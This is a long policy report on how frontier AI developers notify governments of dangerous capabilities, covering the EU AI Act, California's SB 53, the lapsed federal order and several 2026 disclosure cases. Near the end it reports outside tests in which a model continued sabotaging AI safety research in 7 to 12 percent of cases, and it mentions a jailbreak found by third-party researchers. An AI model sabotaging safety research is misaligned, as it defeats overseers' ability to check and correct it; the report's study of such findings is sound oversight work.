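The EU's AI Act sets the earliest deadline. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model gaining "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's cut-off. Companies can know that a model will pass this mark before they finish training it because they reserve computing power well in advance, according to Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

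The Commission could therefore hear about a model months before anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. For the same reason, the notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, and for most models a figure for computing power would be enough. Almost every new frontier model exceeds the computing threshold, so officials learn from the notice that another large model is coming but little about what it can do. They may learn more if the company argues that its model should not count as a systemic risk, because it would then have to supply evidence.

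Companies send the more useful information under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it is meeting its duties under the AI Act. Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter agree to send three main things to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

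They send their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They send a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market, though in some cases they may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. They also report serious incidents, with deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

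The framework must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. This is a forecast of the event that a notification promise covers. However, a company may go a year between reviews of its framework, so the forecast could be badly out of date by the time the model arrives.

When the Commission published the first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act. The Commission can fine a company that violates it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger incentive than California's $1 million fine.

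The main gap in the EU AI Act concerns models that a company never puts on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The duty to notify falls on a "provider", which the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu limits to those who place a model on the market or put an AI system into service. A company that trains a model purely to help its own researchers in California could therefore argue that it does not have to notify the Commission.

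The table compares the main duties, using the same six parts as for the companies' promises.

| Duty | Trigger | Decider | Recipient | Content | Deadline | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: incident report | a critical safety incident | the developer | Cal OES | date, short description, why it qualifies, whether it involved in-house use | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk | "materially increased" risk, for deception |
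| California: in-house summary | an assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use | the developer | Cal OES | a summary, with no required details | every three months by default | "another reasonable schedule" |
| New York: incident report (from 2027) | a safety incident | the developer | the state | details of the incident | 72 hours | depends on when the clock starts |
| EU: Article 52 notice | high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | the company; the Commission can also designate a model | European Commission | evidence that the model meets the condition | two weeks, possibly before training ends | the company can contest the classification |
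| EU: Model Report under the code | placing a model on the market | the company | AI Office | risks, test results, safeguards | by market placement, with some extensions | applies to signatories |

### The federal rule that lapsed

The US government briefly had its own reporting rule. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law giving the president powers over industry, to order AI companies to report on their largest models. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states later adopted, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

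A company had to give the government this information even if it had found nothing dangerous and had no plans to release anything. Officials would have received the test results and could have drawn their own conclusions. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

SB 53 replaced only part of what the federal order required. California receives a company's summary of its in-house risk assessments, while the federal order covered the test results themselves. The federal recipient could also consult weapons and cybersecurity experts elsewhere in the government, some of whom work with classified information that a state office would struggle to get.

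### What Congress and California may do next

No federal statute has replaced Biden's order. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in Congress to regulate or promote the industry. One of the best known is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI.

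Other proposals would override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

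Under its own terms, SB 53 gives way to federal law. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring reports itself, companies could stop sending any American government summaries of the risks from using their models in-house. A duty of care would not replace those summaries, because a company can be careful without telling anyone what it has found. Giving officials the power to block models would help more, because they would need information to use it, but a power to block only releases would not cover models that companies keep in-house.

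The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training and use, and more transparency about automated AI research, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also give the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement. Companies do not have to follow these proposals yet.

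*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published eight days earlier, had identified two of the same gaps. It defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies, but concludes that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

### A model used only in-house

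The earlier example of an in-house model shows how much these laws leave out. In that example, a large developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own AI research. Its research progress doubles, which crosses the company's AI research threshold, but nothing has gone wrong.

In California, the company has no incident to report. It also doesn't have to publish a transparency report, which SB 53 requires when a developer makes a new model available to others. The remaining requirement is the summary of in-house risk. The company might reasonably omit the doubling from that summary, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, and loss of control, not by faster research. It would have to mention the doubling only if its assessment treated faster research as part of one of those dangers, for instance because staff could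 no longer follow what the model was doing.

The information can also arrive late. Suppose the model crosses the threshold on 5 January and the company finishes assessing the risk on 10 April. It sent its last summary on 31 March, so the next one goes out on 30 June, and Cal OES learns of the crossing 176 days after it happened. At twice the normal pace, the company would have made nearly a year's progress by then. If it had finished the assessment in March, the wait would have been less than three months.

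From January 2027, the company will have to send a similar summary to Illinois. New York will probably require one too, since the amended RAISE Act follows California's model. But sending a vague summary to more states does not make it more informative, and neither state's 72-hour deadline applies unless there has been an incident.

The European Commission might already know that the model exists. If the company had originally planned to sell it in Europe, the two-week notice could have been due during training. But that notice would not mention the doubling, and the company would not have to submit a Model Report for a model it never put on the market. The AI Office's best clue would be the forecast in the company's framework, if the company had signed the code and included automated research in its risk tiers.

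No federal law would require the company to tell officials in Washington about its faster research, and the voluntary testing framework of June 2026 applies only when a release is planned. The first official to learn of it would most likely be at Cal OES, some months late, and only if the company had linked the faster research to a possible catastrophe.

### What a voluntary promise still adds

A company can promise more than these laws so far require. It can promise to notify a government within days of a capability finding, before any incident occurs, and to include cases where it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI concluded about Astra. It can also promise to send the notice to people with the expertise to act on it, such as those at CAISI and UK AISI, since none of these laws requires a company to send anything to either body.

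Developers could also use these laws to make such a promise binding. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so the developer could add one sentence to it: "We will tell CAISI within 72 hours if we conclude, or cannot rule out, that any model has crossed a threshold in this framework." If the company then failed to report such a finding, the Attorney General could sue. If it deleted the sentence, and the deletion counted as a material change, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

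The company would have to put the sentence in its framework for complying with the law. Anthropic removed its notice clause in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, but the clause was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it keeps separate from its compliance frameworks.

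## What a developer gains and risks by telling

A developer that has voluntarily promised to report dangerous capabilities can interpret that promise narrowly, rewrite it or ignore it. When it finds such a capability in its own model, its decision will depend largely on what it expects to happen after it tells a government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether companies will tell the government about evidence that their systems are "scary or dangerous".

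### Reasons to tell

Officials can help with things a company can't do alone. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer reporting that its model is good at cyberattacks. Federal agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure, so when an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. The scenario is optimistic about how quickly the owners of power stations fix their software, but no developer could organise the repairs by itself.

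A company that reports a dangerous capability first can explain the finding to officials before they hear someone else's version. It can tell them how strong the evidence is and whether competitors' models have the same capability. If officials know about a model and don't object to its release, the company can later say that it didn't make the decision alone. Reporting also makes a company more credible when it asks for regulation, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do.

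Legal protection is currently a weaker reason to tell governments. A notice might help show that a company acted responsibly, but it might also be evidence in court that the company knew of a danger and released the model anyway. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants asked what would protect a developer that reports a risk before it has a fix. Some suggested a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report. Under the version in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a company that finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it could get a reduced penalty or none, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that reporting systems may work better with incentives of this kind.

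### Reasons to wait

Companies worry that a government will leak what they send it. O'Brien and colleagues found that they fear poor security outside the company could expose their intellectual property and trade secrets, or embarrass them. These fears are partly fair, but they also give companies a convenient reason to withhold information. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers can use claims of trade secrecy to shield conduct that harms the public, and that disclosure may be worth its costs even when the secrecy concern is genuine. The concern is weaker for a capability notice than for most disclosures, because a company can report that its model helps novices make a pathogen without revealing how it trained the model.

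If a model can work out classified information about nuclear weapons, the people who prompted it may have broken the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, according to O'Brien and colleagues. A company that reported the result could therefore be implicating its own staff.

Test results are often ambiguous. Suppose that 7 of 20 volunteers complete a laboratory task with a model's help, compared with 4 of 20 without it. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and a larger trial might take months. Staff who suspect a false alarm have an honest reason to wait for the larger trial before telling the government, and by then the company may have released the model.

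A developer can send a notice in almost no time, but the government's response might take a long time. A few weeks' delay can be expensive for a company whose rivals are selling their own models. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

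A company can also avoid having to decide whether to tell by not looking hard for dangerous capabilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists ways to do this, such as putting little effort into a test, skipping it, or giving outside testers a weaker version of the model. A company that never ran the test has technically kept its promise to notify. Charnock and colleagues add that pressure to publish can discourage developers from examining their own practices, because they might have to disclose what they find. Confidential notice should discourage them less than publication does, provided the company trusts the recipient.

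### What led to the order of 12 June

Fear of the government's reaction became much harder to dismiss in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

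The immediate cause of the order was a third party's finding about weak safeguards, not a capability notice from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak for Fable, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), agrees that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report.

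However, a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company gave officials notice of Fable's release several times and that they did not object. If so, Anthropic had done about as much as it could to share responsibility for the launch, but this protected it for only three days.

Anthropic had also told officials who was getting access to Mythos. They approved a list of 111 organisations, but the company later told them that about 50 more had access. Anthropic took several days to name these, and the administration began to review export controls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, which relays a Washington Post report. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identifies it as SK Telecom, citing Wired, and Herrera and Nolan quote the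 company's denial of any such ties. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the Post relied on anonymous sources and that Amazon's executive chairman owns the newspaper.

If the Post is right, Anthropic's own disclosures contributed to the order. But officials approved the list they received in advance and objected to the additions they heard about late. A company could reasonably conclude that it should tell the government more and do so earlier.

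Anthropic's public warnings may also have hurt it. It had said for months that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. Security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

It is unclear whether the jailbreak justified the order. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The two sides also disagree about how much chance the company had to do so. An official described hours of talks early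 on 12 June, while an Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

### Trust between the company and the recipient

Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models on government contracts. The dispute was about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not anything Anthropic had disclosed about a dangerous capability.

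A company's belief that officials want to hurt it still affects disclosure, because the company will expect them to read any finding in the worst light. The digital-rights group EFF called the Pentagon's sanctions retaliation and a signal to other companies to do what the government wants. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. The government did not publish the June order or its reasons for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that this led some people to suspect the government of singling out Anthropic.

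The government's distrust of Anthropic mattered too. A person close to the administration told Wired that the White House had decided it could not trust the company to safeguard its most advanced technology (quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*).

All this makes it harder to choose a recipient. CAISI is not a regulator, so it seems the obvious choice, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter. Emil Michael, who is building the administration's new reporting system, is one of the officials who have publicly attacked Anthropic, according to Kahn. But CAISI helped Anthropic's case. Its researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

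### Whether the order teaches companies to say less

Rational Standard's *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI*, an opinion piece, predicts that other companies will look at what happened to the most transparent developer and decide to build in private and deal with the government as little as possible. This argument depends on four claims:

1. Officials restrict a company because of what they learn about its model.
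2. The restriction is expensive and hard to predict.
3. The company could have avoided it by saying less.
4. Other companies notice this and act on it.

The June order supports the claim that officials restrict companies because of what they learn, although in this case officials learned the crucial fact from Amazon. Under the order, Anthropic lost its two best models for almost three weeks, soon after it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. It could not have predicted this from any published rule, and OpenAI kept selling a model that, on Anthropic's evidence, could find the same flaws. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warns that rules that look arbitrary encourage companies to game them and comply selectively.

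It is much less clear that Anthropic could have avoided the order by telling the government less. Amazon's researchers could use Fable, so they could find the jailbreak regardless of what Anthropic disclosed. Outsiders can't find a jailbreak in a model that a company uses only in-house. Hypothetical figures can illustrate how much the chance of outside discovery matters. Suppose a restriction would cost a developer $500 million, and officials are more likely to impose one if they hear about the danger from someone other than the developer.

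| | Released model | In-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a restriction if the developer tells | 10% | 10% |
| Expected cost of telling | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chance that officials find out if it stays silent | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of a restriction if they find out that way | 30% | 30% |
| Expected cost of silence | $75 million | $7.5 million |

On these figures, the developer is better off telling the government about the released model but not about the in-house one. Fear of restriction therefore does the most harm with in-house models, because a government has few other ways to find out about them.

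The public record since June mostly suggests that companies have not learned to keep quiet. On 30 June Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when someone identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, and to give officials early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. In August OpenAI published its finding about Astra, and Anthropic disclosed the existence of Model 2. But Anthropic's new promises concern jailbreaks, misuse and testing before "broad release", so they don't clearly cover a finding about a model that stays in-house. And if a company did decide to keep quiet, the public record wouldn't show it. The debate Mills described about keeping future models in-house fits the prediction, but it was about whether the models are safe.

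The main reply to the deterrence argument is that a warning is worthless if nobody may act on it. A government that promised never to restrict a model because of a company's notice might receive more notices, but it could do little about the most alarming ones. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that the June order was arbitrary, came after the release and followed no agreed threshold. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* similarly says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

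I'd be wrong to call that a stalemate, since both sides want officials to have the power to act.

Not knowing how officials will use the information deters companies from disclosing it. Seventeen days before the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise its response to an AI threat and probably overreach. The administration has since kept its testing framework secret, although it reportedly finalised the document in early August (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

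A better system would let officials restrict a dangerous model no matter who reported it, but would not impose extra penalties on a company for what it promptly revealed. Companies also need some idea of which findings will lead to which responses. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how far they take users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. A similar scale for capabilities would let a developer estimate the government's reaction before reporting one.

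### What flexible wording allows

Vague wording makes it easier for a company to stay silent, because it can do so without breaking its promise. Google, for example, does not have to notify the government once it judges that its safeguards have mitigated a risk. Even honest people could get this judgement wrong, because they work for a company that wants to release the model and may have built the safeguards themselves.

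An employee who knew about an unreported finding could point to a broken promise if the clause were firm, but under Google's clause could only say that colleagues had been too confident, which is much harder to prove.

Such judgements can differ widely, as they did over the Fable jailbreak. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and its own safeguards strong, while officials considered it a threat to national security. Under Google's wording, Anthropic's view of the risk would not have obliged it to tell the government anything. Anthropic's later tests support its view, but officials could not have known this on 11 June, and another company might misjudge a more serious problem.

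There is a serious case for flexible wording, though. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues for mandatory reporting of capabilities, concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Translating a score into a level of risk is hard, and setting clear red lines is harder. A rigid trigger could also overwhelm officials with false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues cite CyberTipline, an American reporting system for online child abuse material, which has had trouble managing its reports. A company may also want to avoid committing itself to an agency that could later become insecure or hostile, a worry that seems more reasonable since June.

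Companies may also be more willing to leave a promise in place if it gives them some discretion. Anthropic's firm clause is no longer in force, while Google's heavily qualified one still is. Two cases don't prove much, but demanding strict wording could leave governments with no promise at all.

These points justify flexibility about what counts as dangerous, but not leaving out a deadline or letting a company skip the notice because it trusts its own safeguards. Google could commit to telling the government whenever a model reaches a critical level, or whenever it can't rule this out, and to explaining in the same notice why it believes its safeguards are good enough. Officials could then disagree while there was still time to act.

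## Notifications known to have taken place

Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it briefed US officials on how good the model was at breaking into computers. This is the fullest public example of a developer telling a government about a dangerous capability, and Anthropic's safety policy did not require it. When companies have declared that a model reached one of their own thresholds, it is usually easier to find out whether a government body tested the model than whether anyone told that body about the finding.

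The best evidence that a company notified a government is confirmation from that government, which has little reason to invent a notification. A company's own statement is weaker evidence, because the company benefits from looking open. Reports from unnamed sources are weaker still, because readers can't judge what the sources knew or wanted. Quotes from an unnamed "company official" count here as company statements, because they give the company's position.

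### The Mythos briefings

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. In later tests, the model found and exploited zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers.

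Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on the same day. It omitted the old notice clause and the footnote on models that Anthropic did not deploy publicly, a category that included Mythos Preview. There is no evidence that Anthropic timed the change to avoid giving notice, and it later briefed officials anyway.

The public first heard of Mythos in late March, when a misconfigured website exposed a draft Anthropic blog post describing the model's hacking abilities, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Axios did not name the officials or give a date for the first warning.

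The date of Anthropic's warnings matters because the leak alerted attackers as well as officials. Fortune, citing Axios, wrote on 10 April that Anthropic had warned officials at least a month earlier, which would be well before the leak. But the Axios report was published on 29 March, only 12 days before Fortune's, and described the warnings as still going on.

Anthropic's own account also leaves it unclear whether the briefings began before the leak. A spokesperson said that the company had briefed senior officials "prior to any external release", according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If "external release" includes giving those partners access, the briefings probably began before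 the leak, but if it means only the announcement, they could have begun after the leak.

According to the spokesperson, the briefings covered the model's "full capabilities", including its uses in cyberattack and defence, as well as the risks and how Anthropic was managing them. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* reports that a company official named two agencies that were briefed, CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect federal networks and essential services such as water and power. In the announcement, Anthropic mentioned only "ongoing discussions with US government officials".

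These statements do not specify whether Anthropic handed over test results or only described them. Hacking is the only specific ability they mention, yet Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos Preview might save even experts substantial time on work relevant to chemical and biological weapons. "Full capabilities" may have included this ability, but a biosecurity official would have to ask colleagues at CISA or CAISI to find out.

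About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call about AI security with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and two cybersecurity companies. heise online reported the call, citing CNBC, which relied on two unnamed sources. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about the model. Contacting the developer's competitors and then the likely targets is what officials should do when they have just learned of a dangerous capability, but none of these reports establishes that the briefings prompted the call.

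In mid-April, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, confirmed that the company had talked to the Trump administration about Mythos. He said that "the government has to know about this stuff" and promised that "we'll talk to them about the next models as well", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Clark expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese models with freely downloadable weights to match them in a year to 18 months. On that forecast, officials who had been warned had a few months to prepare.

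The government's own statements don't confirm the earlier briefings. The White House described a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive on 17 April as "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), but the meeting took place ten days after the announcement. MeriTalk reported that a Pentagon official called Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us" at a public event on 14 May, when the model was already public knowledge. CISA declined to comment when Axios asked about Mythos.

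The evidence for the briefings is Anthropic's own statement, but it is strong evidence. A named executive made the statement on the record, and Anthropic identified agencies that could have contradicted it. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time and would have had little reason to protect the company from embarrassment.

### No clause required the briefings

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy are the ones to check against the Mythos briefings, rather than version 2.2, which contained the notice clause. Anthropic lists version 3.0 as effective from 24 February and version 3.1 from 2 April, so one or the other was in force throughout the period when staff were using the model before the announcement. Neither version commits the company to telling a government that a model has become dangerous.

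Even a notice clause tied to the thresholds in version 3.1 would not have covered the hacking, because Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks in that version. The company states in the system card that its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release.

The old clause required a notice for a model that needed more than ASL-2 protections. It would probably have applied to Mythos, because Anthropic used protections at least as strong as ASL-3 in response to the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, so the notice could have left out hacking.

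Anthropic published the system card 42 days after staff began using the model. Its 30-day deadline for analysing risky internal models ran from its own decision that a model qualified, and it has given no date for such a decision, so the 42-day gap doesn't show that it missed the deadline.

Clark's promise about "the next models" is broader than the policy in that it does not depend on a threshold. But it is a remark by one executive, so Anthropic could stop giving these briefings without editing any document.

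### The agency that was told but could not use the model

Axios' *Scoop* cites two sources who said CISA did not have access to Mythos Preview in the weeks after its announcement. More than 40 companies and organisations had access. The National Security Agency was also using the model, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CAISI was reportedly testing it.

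CISA would normally work out how a model like Mythos could help power companies and water systems defend themselves. It had been told that Mythos could find flaws in their software, but it couldn't run the model to see which ones or how quickly an attacker might use them.

The cause is unclear. Anthropic had told Platformer that it was available to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not tell whether the government was taking up the offer. By 16 April the White House and Anthropic were discussing wider federal use, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was leading the response instead, according to Axios'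 *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*.

CISA got full access in June, about two months after the announcement. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reports that, according to a US official, the White House had still not given the agency clear rules for using the model. That delay took up a large part of the head start Clark had described. Anthropic had briefed the right agency early enough, but the briefing could not make up for CISA's lack of access, staff and instructions.

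State officials seem to have worked from public information. On 28 April the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the office that receives developers' confidential risk summaries under SB 53, issued a bulletin called *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). It cites Anthropic's published documents, security companies and Reuters, and gives the release date as 14 April, a week after the actual date. An office with a detailed private notice would probably have got the date right. California may still have known more than the bulletin shows, because a public bulletin would not quote a confidential summary.

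### What British officials found for themselves

UK AISI has published its own test results for Mythos Preview, directly confirming that a government knew what the model could do. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and was the only model ever to complete all 32, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

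UK AISI probably knew this before the announcement. Anthropic wrote in the system card that "government organizations" had tested the model, without naming them, and described an outside test of an early version. In that test, Mythos became the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task that would take an expert more than 10 hours. The description closely matches UK AISI's test.

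Outside testers also studied whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. They gave it records of work in which an AI had already begun sabotaging the research, and watched whether it continued. An early version actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not name these testers either, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* identifies them as UK AISI.

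On this evidence, British officials learned more from their tests than American officials are known to have learned from the briefings. The tests gave the British numbers, a comparison with earlier models, and a finding about sabotage that the company's statements on the briefings don't mention.

Anthropic reportedly declined to let UK AISI test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to selected US organisations, but Ticong points out that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite similar restrictions.

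Clark had promised to talk to the Trump administration about future models, so the British decision would not break his promise. In June, an unnamed source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had received several notices of Fable 5's release, which is some evidence that the company kept the promise for that model. The notices concerned a launch, so they may not have included any capability finding.

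### Anthropic's first ASL-3 model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 of its policy took effect. The policy's promise to notify government was in force, so this release is the clearest test of whether the company kept it.

In one trial, plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high for quality when people made them with Claude Opus 4 as when they had only the internet, according to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025). Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a "precautionary and provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold.

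The better reading is that Anthropic owed the US government a notice. Anthropic could argue that the clause did not apply because it never decided the model *required* ASL-3, but that argument is weak because version 2.2 treated failing to rule out a threshold the same as crossing it.

Techzim reports that the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, tested Opus 4 jointly with UK AISI before release. At least one US agency therefore knew about the model and had its own evidence of its capabilities. But Anthropic used those tests to help decide whether to apply ASL-3, so the institute could have finished its work without hearing the decision. It is unknown whether Anthropic then told the institute or any other federal office.

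Anthropic had plenty of time to notify the US government before the launch. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had begun preparing the safeguards because it expected near-future models to be at growing risk of meeting the threshold. Anthropic also told the press in advance: TIME interviewed Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, about the model's biological abilities and accidentally published the article about three hours before the launch. The evidence that the US government knew about the finding beforehand is weaker than the evidence that TIME did.

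Anthropic may still have kept its promise, since a single private email would have been enough. It could settle the question by safely publishing the date of the notice and the name of the office that received it, because these details would not help anyone build a weapon.

### OpenAI's and Google's declared findings

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. Like Anthropic, it described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. According to OpenAI, UK AISI had been testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse since May, so British officials at least knew that OpenAI was preparing for that risk.

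The first High rating in cybersecurity came on 5 February 2026, for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. This was also a precaution.

OpenAI gave the public some warning both times. In June 2025 it said it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, and in December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Officials who read these posts had a month or two to prepare. But a forecast about future models is much less useful than notice that a particular model has reached the level, and it is unknown whether OpenAI gave any agency that notice before either launch. It is also unknown whether any agency got such notice about Astra in August 2026, when the company announced its finding the morning after reaching it.

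Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's promise to share information with governments does not cover alert thresholds, so the company did not have to tell any government about these results before publishing them, and it is unknown whether it did.

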